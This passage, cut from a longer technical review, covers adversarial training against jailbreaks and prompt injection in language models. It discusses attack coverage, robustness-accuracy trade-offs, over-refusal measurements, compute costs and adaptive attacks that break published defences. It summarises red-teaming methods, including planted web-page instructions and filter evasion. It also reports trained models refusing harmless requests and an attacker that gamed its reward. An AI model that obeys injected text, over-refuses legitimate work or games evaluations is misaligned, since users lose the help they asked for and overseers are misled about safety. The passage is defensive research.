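| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B counts as undefended here, although OpenAI had already trained it to rank instructions by their source. Static attacks hardly distinguish the defences. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE both had an average attack success rate below 1% against AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive attacks used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well do better. He and colleagues also ran a single round of attack and training, so they couldn't find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

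### Other ways to widen coverage

PIPETTE learns its list of strategies from the attacks it finds, while other systems start from a list that people have written. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) keeps jailbreak prompts in a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites prompts from the grid to fit other cells, and a new prompt replaces the old one in its cell if a judge finds it more effective. A highly effective trick can therefore fill only the cells for its own style, which leaves the rest open for different attacks.

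*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection. It uses a published taxonomy of how attackers construct injection text, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For every scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique, then revises the failed ones using a judge's comments. The attacker needs no training. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, AutoPI found at least one working injection for over 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker tested exceeded 65%. It also succeeded in more than 70% of the scenarios.

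Refining an injection that already works well can break scenarios in fewer attempts, but it uses fewer techniques. In a system called ASPIRE, a search that only refined known attacks had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

Coverage matters for testing as well as for training, because a test that omits the attacks a model resists least makes the model look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the turns of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but apparently didn't pursue it far enough.

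A written taxonomy is easy to inspect and lets researchers compare attackers on the same scale, but an attacker gets no credit for a technique that isn't on the list. AutoPI also uses one sub-technique at a time, while the typical injection template in the taxonomy's source data combines three techniques. PIPETTE can reward unlisted strategies and combinations, but only if its grader recognises them as new.

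Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 has a similar aim to PIPETTE's. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it earns rewards for fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model, but not for new wordings. They also report that large developers use unpublished or partly target-specific sets of strategies, so their coverage can't be compared with anyone else's. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead used a varied population of defenders, which made any single trick less useful.

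### Does coverage cause the gain?

PIPETTE's attacker covered more strategies and produced better defenders, but it also differed from RL-Hammer and PISmith in other ways. It collected more injections and worked on 12 tasks per step, while the other two worked on four. Over 250 steps, it therefore visited each of the 560 tasks about five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. It also began with fine-tuning on some of the simpler attack templates from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for testing. The evaluation left out those templates, but fine-tuning on them may still have taught the attacker a useful style. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and say they haven't established low coverage as the sole cause of the gap.

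The training method mattered at least as much as the collection of attacks. Qwen3-4B had a worst-case ASR of 47.5% after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks but 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks. If the attacks had simply lacked the strategies the model needed, both methods should have failed. Some of the 35-point difference may come from the fine-tuned model's greater caution, but its benign utility was only 7 points lower.

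Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on less varied attacks and got the same robustness. This counts against an earlier explanation of catastrophic overfitting, which was that the training attacks were not varied enough.

Damianakis and Psounis cite two experiments that provide more direct evidence. In one, researchers added generated injections to a model's adversarial training, but most of them followed two templates. This made the model slightly worse at resisting an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the other, which concerned jailbreaks, models trained on a wider range of attack skills resisted unseen attacks better than models trained on the same amount of less varied data. Anthropic has also described a weakness that came from a gap in training. Early versions of a model that had learned to recognise injections in tool results became more likely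 to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted.

Coverage therefore probably causes part of the gain. To measure how much of PIPETTE's advantage comes from coverage, researchers would need to train defenders on equally large collections from the same tasks, varying only the number of strategies, and test them on more than 40 cases.

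## What does worst-case training cost?

Training a model on its worst case can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, make it refuse harmless requests, stop an agent from finishing its tasks, and multiply the training compute. A method may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The loss of ordinary accuracy is the best understood of the four problems because researchers ran into it first, in image classifiers.

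### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points of ordinary accuracy when they trained it against attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which some loss is unavoidable.

The task is to predict a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature matches the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time, but averaging all 100 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

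Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.6. This moves the weak features' mean from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, so their average predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The shift can't change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is $\delta$, then

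$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones on about 5% of ordinary inputs, and the weak features are almost always correct on these. A classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs can therefore follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones on 95% of inputs and is correct on all of those. Following it in a fifth of those cases gives 19% accuracy. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points.

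*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet classifiers. On its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60%. A model that can tell dog breeds apart has to be sensitive to small details, which an attacker can alter.

### A price for robustness

TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, turns the trade-off into a setting:

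$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the model gives for $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term.

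Suppose two models classify an image with two possible classes. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 under attack. The second gives it 0.8, which falls to 0.75. The first model's ordinary loss is lower (0.11 against 0.22), but the second term of its TRADES loss, before multiplying by $\beta$, is much higher (0.23 against 0.01). The first model therefore has the lower total loss when $\beta$ is below about 0.54, and the second does when $\beta$ is above that.

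The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model can bring it to zero by giving every image the same probabilities. Only the first term penalizes such a model. A language model can reach the same degenerate solution by refusing every request.

### Whether real data force the choice

The theorem assumes that the classes overlap once the attacker has altered the inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image data may not meet this assumption. If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the attacker's budget, no altered image can be within reach of both classes. A classifier that is both accurate and robust then exists, and any loss comes from training failing to find it.

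Although such a classifier exists, 50,000 training images may not be enough to learn it, so part of the gap may come from limited data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a project that adversarially trained a classifier with about 1 billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. It classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and 71% of attacked ones. The best robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues had measured on ImageNet, under the same limit on pixel changes, was 37.3%. AdvXL scaled up both the model and the data, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that much of the earlier gap was not inevitable.

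### Exams that a refusing model can pass

In language models, the damage hardly shows in the usual measures of capability. *MixAT*, by Dékány and colleagues, reports usefulness scores for the models whose robustness it compares. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, MT-Bench grades answers in conversation, and XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. All figures are out of 100.

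| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests answered | At least one attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 33.6 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 54.8 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 70.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, paraphrases only | 56.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 55.8 | 54.3 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
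| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 81.1 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 80.7 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 7.5 |

MixAT lowers MMLU scores by less than two points, but the Llama and Qwen models trained with it refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Dékány and colleagues say their method keeps utility high, which is a fair description of the MMLU results but hard to reconcile with the XSTest refusals.

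Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually run benchmarks without the chat template, which is partly why refusals don't show up in the scores. The ARC benchmark compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model has no way to refuse.

Conversation scores vary much more between models. After the embedding training that Fu and Wang tested, Mistral-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 91% to 16%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 91% to 77%. Nobody has explained this gap, which is large enough to make any single figure for the performance lost to adversarial training unreliable.

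### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest pairs safe requests with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, uses harmless prompts that are closer to the border between safe and unsafe.

Scores on these benchmarks differ widely. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused 5.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 25.3% in a third benchmark called OKTest, and 67.2% in OR-Bench. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured a similar 4.2% on XSTest for the same model, but only 11.1% on OR-Bench. They may have used a different part of OR-Bench or counted refusals differently.

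The measured over-refusal rate also depends on the judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of counting refusals by Gemma models. LlamaGuard-3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, usually gave lower over-refusal rates for fine-tuned models than a search for typical refusal phrases. A refusal is harmless text, so a harm detector should not be expected to flag it. The phrase search misses refusals in unusual words. Comparing a model before and after training therefore means little unless both measurements use the same prompts and the same judge.

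Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts across 21 open models. Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused 40.7% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.2% of the harmful ones. But the audit used fixed prompts and didn't search for attacks. When Fu and Wang attacked the same Qwen model with GCG, 71% of attempts succeeded. The audit shows that a model can over-refuse and still comply with harmful prompts, but not what happens to one model as its developers reduce its attack success rate.

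### Why refusing is so easy to learn

An attack success rate counts harmful answers, so a refusal never raises it. If all the training requests are harmful, a model that refuses everything does as well as one that can distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones. Refusing everything is also easier to learn. Xhonneux and colleagues trained their models to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", which a model can learn to produce without learning to tell requests apart.

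Models can also learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their content. The training requests were mostly commands, and the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" just as it refused "Tell me how to build a bomb". When Xhonneux and colleagues began the same requests with "Could you please", it answered both, so the model had become less useful without becoming safe.

For prompt injection, refusing is a failure in itself. A user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox still wants the summary when one of the emails contains an attack, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work succeeds if the agent stops. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks and learns to stop whenever a document contains a command. If 30% of ordinary documents contain one, such as "please reply by Friday", and these are no harder than the rest, it will complete only 56%. (He and colleagues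 saw something like this in fine-tuned Llama models, which finished less than half as many tasks as before.)

### Making robustness cheaper

The simplest remedy is to train on harmless requests as well, which Mazeika and colleagues found necessary to stop R2D2 from refusing everything. Some of these requests need to look harmful, because a model trained only on ordinary conversations can learn to answer those and still refuse anything with an alarming word in it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had an attacking model rewrite permitted requests to look forbidden. In one task, the system message contains a password and a note that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

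A second approach is to penalise drift from the original model. In CAPO, the loss for each harmful request is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $h$ is the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one under attack, minus the original model's log-odds without an attack. The loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, so training stops pushing once it reaches that margin. At $\beta = 0.25$, the target is 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe answer by about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 and the odds rise about 150-fold. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the settings on a small Gemma model, lower values of $\beta$ gave more robustness and less usefulness. The penalty looks only at harmful requests, so it protects ordinary answers indirectly.

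Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training is meant to protect usefulness more directly, by penalising changes in predictions on harmless conversations. When Dékány and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 85% to 10%, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of harmful requests. The model still answered 93.2% of XSTest requests, but its score on the easier ARC questions fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, so the penalty did not fully protect its usefulness.

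Developers can also adjust the trade-off after training. Dékány and colleagues stored the changes from training as a separate set of weights, which they could scale before adding them to the original model. Between half and full strength, the MixAT model stayed robust and lost little usefulness. Beyond full strength, over-refusal rose quickly.

For agents, the most natural remedy is to reward the finished task, as *GPT-Red* does for its defenders.

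### GPT-5.6 and the academic results

In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI says that all of GPT-5.6's normal capabilities "remain unaffected" by training against GPT-Red's attacks, and that it checked this with over-refusal tests it designed itself. The scores don't appear in the text of the announcement or the paper. The academic models above lost a great deal, so either OpenAI has found a much better method or the two groups are measuring different things.

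*IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, reports scores. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow system messages over conflicting lower-priority instructions, using an attacker that searched against the current version of the model. They also included some tasks on ordinary skills such as writing and tool use. All figures are in percent.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
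| Harmless requests in TensorTrust, a password game | 91 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 83 | 83 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 93 | 94 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

Over-refusal rose by at most a point in TensorTrust. The success rate on harmless versions of the training tasks rose from 79% to 100%, but the model had practised on very similar tasks. The losses were in the two chat measures. A developer who tested only science and mathematics would have missed them, and could have concluded that "normal capabilities" were unaffected even though the answers had become slightly worse to read.

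Differences in training data are probably the main reason OpenAI's results are better than the academic ones. The academic methods take a finished model and train it for a few hundred steps, mostly on blunt harmful requests with refusals as answers, whereas OpenAI adds attacks to a long training run full of ordinary tasks. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 were also mainly prompt injections, where the right response is to continue the original task. Jailbreak training has to teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and over-refusal happens when the model gets that distinction wrong. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since after MixAT training a 32-billion-parameter model refused more XSTest requests than a 7-billion-parameter one. But without published scores for GPT-5.6, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap comes from differences in measurement.

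### A compute budget

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the model, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. A search that follows the gradient for $k$ steps adds about $k$ more of each. If developers attack a share $s$ of the examples, the cost relative to ordinary training is roughly

$$1+sk$$

Taking ten search steps on every example multiplies training compute by 11. Taking ten steps on a tenth of the examples, or one step on every example, only doubles it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step CAPO was about as robust as the ten-step version, with slightly worse usefulness. But one-step training has collapsed suddenly on images, which is a reason to check one-step CAPO models with stronger attacks.

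Searching over tokens takes far more computation than attacking embeddings. R2D2 uses 2,570 passes per prompt, of which only 5 are backward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward one, so this equals about 860 forward-and-backward pairs, compared with 10 for an embedding attack. Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times as many passes for all of R2D2's training as for CAPO's, and their totals imply about 708 times as many as for CAT's.

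The bills differ by less than that. Dékány and colleagues estimated these costs for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Search | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens | 128 (A100) | $192 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 13 (A100) | $20 |
| MixAT | Paraphrases and embeddings | 8 (A100) | $11 |
| MixAT with 10% GCG prompts | Also tokens | 16 (H200) | $80 |

R2D2 used only about ten times as much compute as CAT, partly because GPUs can test many candidate suffixes at once. In these experiments, compute was the least serious of the four drawbacks. Fu and Wang's run on Mistral-7B, which ruined the model's chat answers, took less than 16 minutes.

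With a trained attacker, most of the compute is used before the first attack. Suppose training the attacker takes as much compute as a million pairs of forward and backward passes through the defender, and each attack then takes the equivalent of 10 pairs, including a few trial runs. The average is 1,010 pairs per attack over 1,000 attacks, which is more than token search needs, but only 20 over 100,000 attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a production model, so an attacker like it makes sense only for a developer who will use it heavily. Attacks on agents also take more compute than attacks on chatbots, since a single trial may involve a long task with many tool calls.

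### Paying for more reasoning instead

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning could replace adversarial training, using two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker, who controlled a passage they had been told to ignore, tried to make them answer 42. In another, they looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". On tasks like these, where failure is clearly defined, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

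Letting a model reason longer requires no advance knowledge of the attacks, and it generally improves ordinary answers instead of making them worse. It didn't reliably help with harmful requests, because an attacking model often found wording for which a detailed answer didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning doesn't make an ambiguous rule clearer. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack that gets the model to reason less.

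Reasoning can't restore information that the model never received. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a vision model without adversarial training described attacked images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the images from those descriptions. Letting Claude reason for up to 16,000 tokens did not make the classifications more robust, and adversarially trained vision models did better.

In newer models, training still seems to add protection that reasoning doesn't. *GPT-Red* compares GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, both at high reasoning levels, on attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-5.1's long reasoning gave it little protection.

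Developers pay for training once, but they pay for reasoning on every request. If 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning per request cost one cent, the $53 that Dékány and colleagues spent on training a 32-billion-parameter model with MixAT would cover 5,300 requests. Compute for extra reasoning would therefore cost a busy service much more than compute for training, though extra reasoning spares users the refusals that came with MixAT.

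## Does the robustness last when attackers adapt?

Robustness can fail in three ways. Attackers may find a kind of attack that training didn't include. They may put more effort into familiar kinds, with more attempts, more compute or more skilled people. Or someone may change the model after adversarial training. Few studies of durability test all three. A benchmark of static attacks is a weak test of new attacks and doesn't test greater effort or later changes.

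### Early evidence from fiction and Go

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on those passages. This adversarial training raised the time a contractor needed to find a failure from about 20 minutes to 44. When contractors had a software tool that helped them edit the text, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26.

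The training doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, but one person could still find one in under an hour. Better tools also cancel much of the gain. After the training, a contractor with the tool needed only six minutes more than an unaided contractor had needed before it. Ziegler and colleagues tested the kinds of attack they had trained on, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle unfamiliar ones.

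*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of adversarial training on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human but that earlier researchers had beaten with simple strategies. One method added hand-built positions based on known exploits to KataGo's training. The other alternated between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo against it. Retraining helped against the known attacks, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of its games against the version trained on hand-built positions and 81% against the version trained in rounds.

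Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variants of the original exploit, so the retrained programs had not learned to resist attacks similar to those they had already seen. Repeating the inner search after each update was not enough to make them robust, even though Go should be an easy case for adversarial training. The rules never change, nobody disputes who won, and the program can play millions of games against itself.

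### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the broadest test on language models, from October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences. They chose the most promising attack for each defence and adapted it. Attackers could change their approach as well as try harder, so the test combined the effects of new attacks and greater effort. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the 12.

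The three kinds of attacker had different access and resources. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning received the defended system's outputs, the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence and, for most targets, the probability the system assigned to the attacker's desired answer. It ran 32 sessions on each test case, with five attempts per session. An automated search, which used a language model to revise earlier attempts, could make up to 800 queries per scenario but had no access to the model's weights. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

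Three of the 12 defences work by training the model itself: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Attacks using reinforcement learning broke circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench cases and StruQ in every case tried. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a static attack and 96% with their search. They checked the successful attacks by hand, which was necessary because automatic scoring can mislead. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker at one point learned to score highly without demonstrating a real weakness.

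The other nine defences did little better. Defences that only add instructions to the prompt failed almost completely on most models. Four filters, which screen an agent's inputs or outputs with a separate model, let through between 71% and more than 90% of attacks in the main tests. In those tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, a considerable advantage that a real attacker might not have.

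Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't change such a plan, so the attack fails. These designs work only for tasks the agent can plan in advance, but their protection doesn't depend on whether the model has learned to recognise attacks.

### How much effort the training added

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. The final success rate supports this, but training did have an effect, as seen in their query counts. The table gives results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, except for benign utility, which is measured on the whole benchmark. All figures except the query counts are percentages. PIGuard is one of the filters.

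| Model | Benign utility | Static ASR | ASR under search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.7 | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 73.2 | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with PIGuard | 30.9 | 1 | 61 | 45 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B with PIGuard | 38.1 | 0 | 64 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.2 | 0 | 75 | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, so the first two rows show what its training achieved. The search needed 37 queries instead of 14 for a typical success. The same pattern appears when either model runs behind one of the other defences. In all eight pairings, the search needed between two and six times as many queries against Meta-SecAlign as against the original model. (The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke.)

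Whether 23 extra queries matter depends on where the attacker makes them. A service that watches for repeated suspicious requests might catch an attacker who needs 37 attempts but miss one who needs 14. But an attacker hiding an injection in an email can practise on a private copy of the agent and send only the version that works. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so practising on it takes little more than a rented GPU. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual standard in computer security and assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of compute. By that standard, a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure. Under Ziegler and colleagues' measure, Meta-SecAlign would get some credit for slowing attackers down.

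GPT-5 Mini is the most resistant of the models in the table that have no added defence. None of the static attacks worked on it, but the search broke three quarters of the scenarios, which shows how little a static test can reveal. Nasr and colleagues believe that several searches in parallel would break most of the rest, though they didn't test this. Their searches usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so fresh starts would probably help more than longer runs.

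A small budget can also hide a weakness completely, because an evaluator who stops early may see only failed attacks. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacking model's early attempts were simple and all failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then improved quickly until it could break the defence reliably.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios. Each scenario was broken by at least one contestant, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because each scenario had many contestants, up to several hundred, while the search ran once with no restarts. If each of 200 attackers has a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly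 more than the search, and the other two broke fewer.

The contest also shows that the attack success rate per attempt can differ widely from the rate per case. In one challenge, the defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, which would look excellent in a report of attempts, but the scenario still counts as broken. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success, and a contest with prize money easily produces that many.

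Automated attackers may now be stronger than human ones. In OpenAI's July 2026 comparison, GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than human testers did, although GPT-Red could query its target and the testers had worked under different conditions. The October 2025 results are therefore better read as a minimum for what a determined attacker can now do.

### Does searching during training make the difference?

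Nasr and colleagues argue from these failures that training on fixed or weak attacks doesn't generalise. They say adversarial training is known to give meaningful robustness only when it searches for attacks inside the training loop, and that even then the robustness covers only the space of attacks used in that search.

Their experiments fit this argument but don't test it. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on injections from templates, and circuit breakers were trained on harmful answers without any attacks on the prompt. To show that the search makes the difference, the researchers would have had to train a language model with a strong search and attack it in the same way. Their evidence that such training works comes from image classifiers, which, unlike language models, face a precisely defined set of attacks.

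One of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, did use a min-max objective. Its developers fine-tuned this detector against attacks meant to evade it, and they reported that it missed almost none, including attacks produced with GCG. The reinforcement learning attacker bypassed it in every case and made the protected model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Searching for attacks during training was evidently not sufficient here, probably because that search was much weaker than the later attacker. One-step training fails on images in the same way.

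Other experiments suggest that searching for new attacks during training does help. MixAT protected models much less well when Dékány and colleagues generated all its attacks in advance, and in OpenAI's small runs, self-play worked better than training against a frozen attacker. But PIPETTE's defenders resisted most adaptive attacks after training on a fixed collection of attacks, though the attacker in those tests was a small model.

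The evidence therefore doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, that only attacks found inside the training loop give real robustness. A more defensible conclusion is that a defender's robustness depends on how thorough the search it trained against was. That would explain why the October 2025 defences failed without implying that large-scale self-play must fail too. GPT-5.6 trained against a much more capable opponent than any of those defences did, but it still failed against many of GPT-Red's attacks in OpenAI's hardest held-out tests. Training against a strong opponent therefore doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar attacks.

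### Hardening in rounds

Developers of production models mostly treat robustness as ongoing maintenance. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. The team fine-tuned Gemini to continue with the user's task despite injections that automated attackers had found, then let the attackers adapt to the new model. This made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its general ability, but some attacks still worked. Defences that looked strong against static attacks did much worse once the attackers adapted, and more capable models weren't automatically more secure. The tests measured robustness to attackers who put in more effort, using kinds of attack that the team itself had chosen.

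OpenAI follows a similar cycle for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find exploits, so that the company can patch them before anyone uses them. It doesn't expect the cycle to end. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering.

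If that is right, durability depends partly on speed. A model with known kinds of weakness can be reasonably safe if its developer finds and repairs each weakness before attackers find it. Progress can be quick by developers' own measures, though these cover only the weaknesses developers have found. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model, which was from four months earlier, according to IT Brief UK.

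Developers can quickly deploy a filter against an attack without retraining the model. After a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 led to US export controls, the company brought the model back with an additional classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, so it is evidence that the patch worked but not that the robustness will last.

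### Attack compute against defence compute

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute, so it matters which side gains more from it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classification tasks such as spam detection and open models from several million to about 12 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more compute, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, and the study found no point at which the attacks suddenly stopped improving.

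Adversarial training helped larger models more per example, but each example also took more compute, so larger models gained less robustness for a given amount of compute. For every model studied, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did. Suppose, for example, that when a defender uses 100 times as much compute on adversarial training, attackers need only 10 times as much to keep the same success rate. If both sides increase their compute a hundredfold, attackers will succeed more often than before.

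Howe and colleagues also found that larger models start out more robust once they have had adversarial training. If that trend continued, scaling up the model and its adversarial training together might eventually favour the defender. This extrapolates from models much smaller than current production systems and from tasks with a fixed set of answers, and an agent that reads email can fail in many more ways than a spam filter.

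The comparison also leaves out the total compute each side needs. A developer trains a model once to protect every user, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works on one copy of the model can use it on all of them. The attacker therefore needs far less compute in total than the developer, and even a trend that favours the defender might take a long time to make attacks impractical.

### Contest attacks on production models

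Public contests provide more independent evidence about current models. Gray Swan, which organises such contests, built a benchmark of indirect prompt injections with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attacks aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or making payments. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another.

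Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports Gray Swan's measurements. The table shows the probability, in percent, that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

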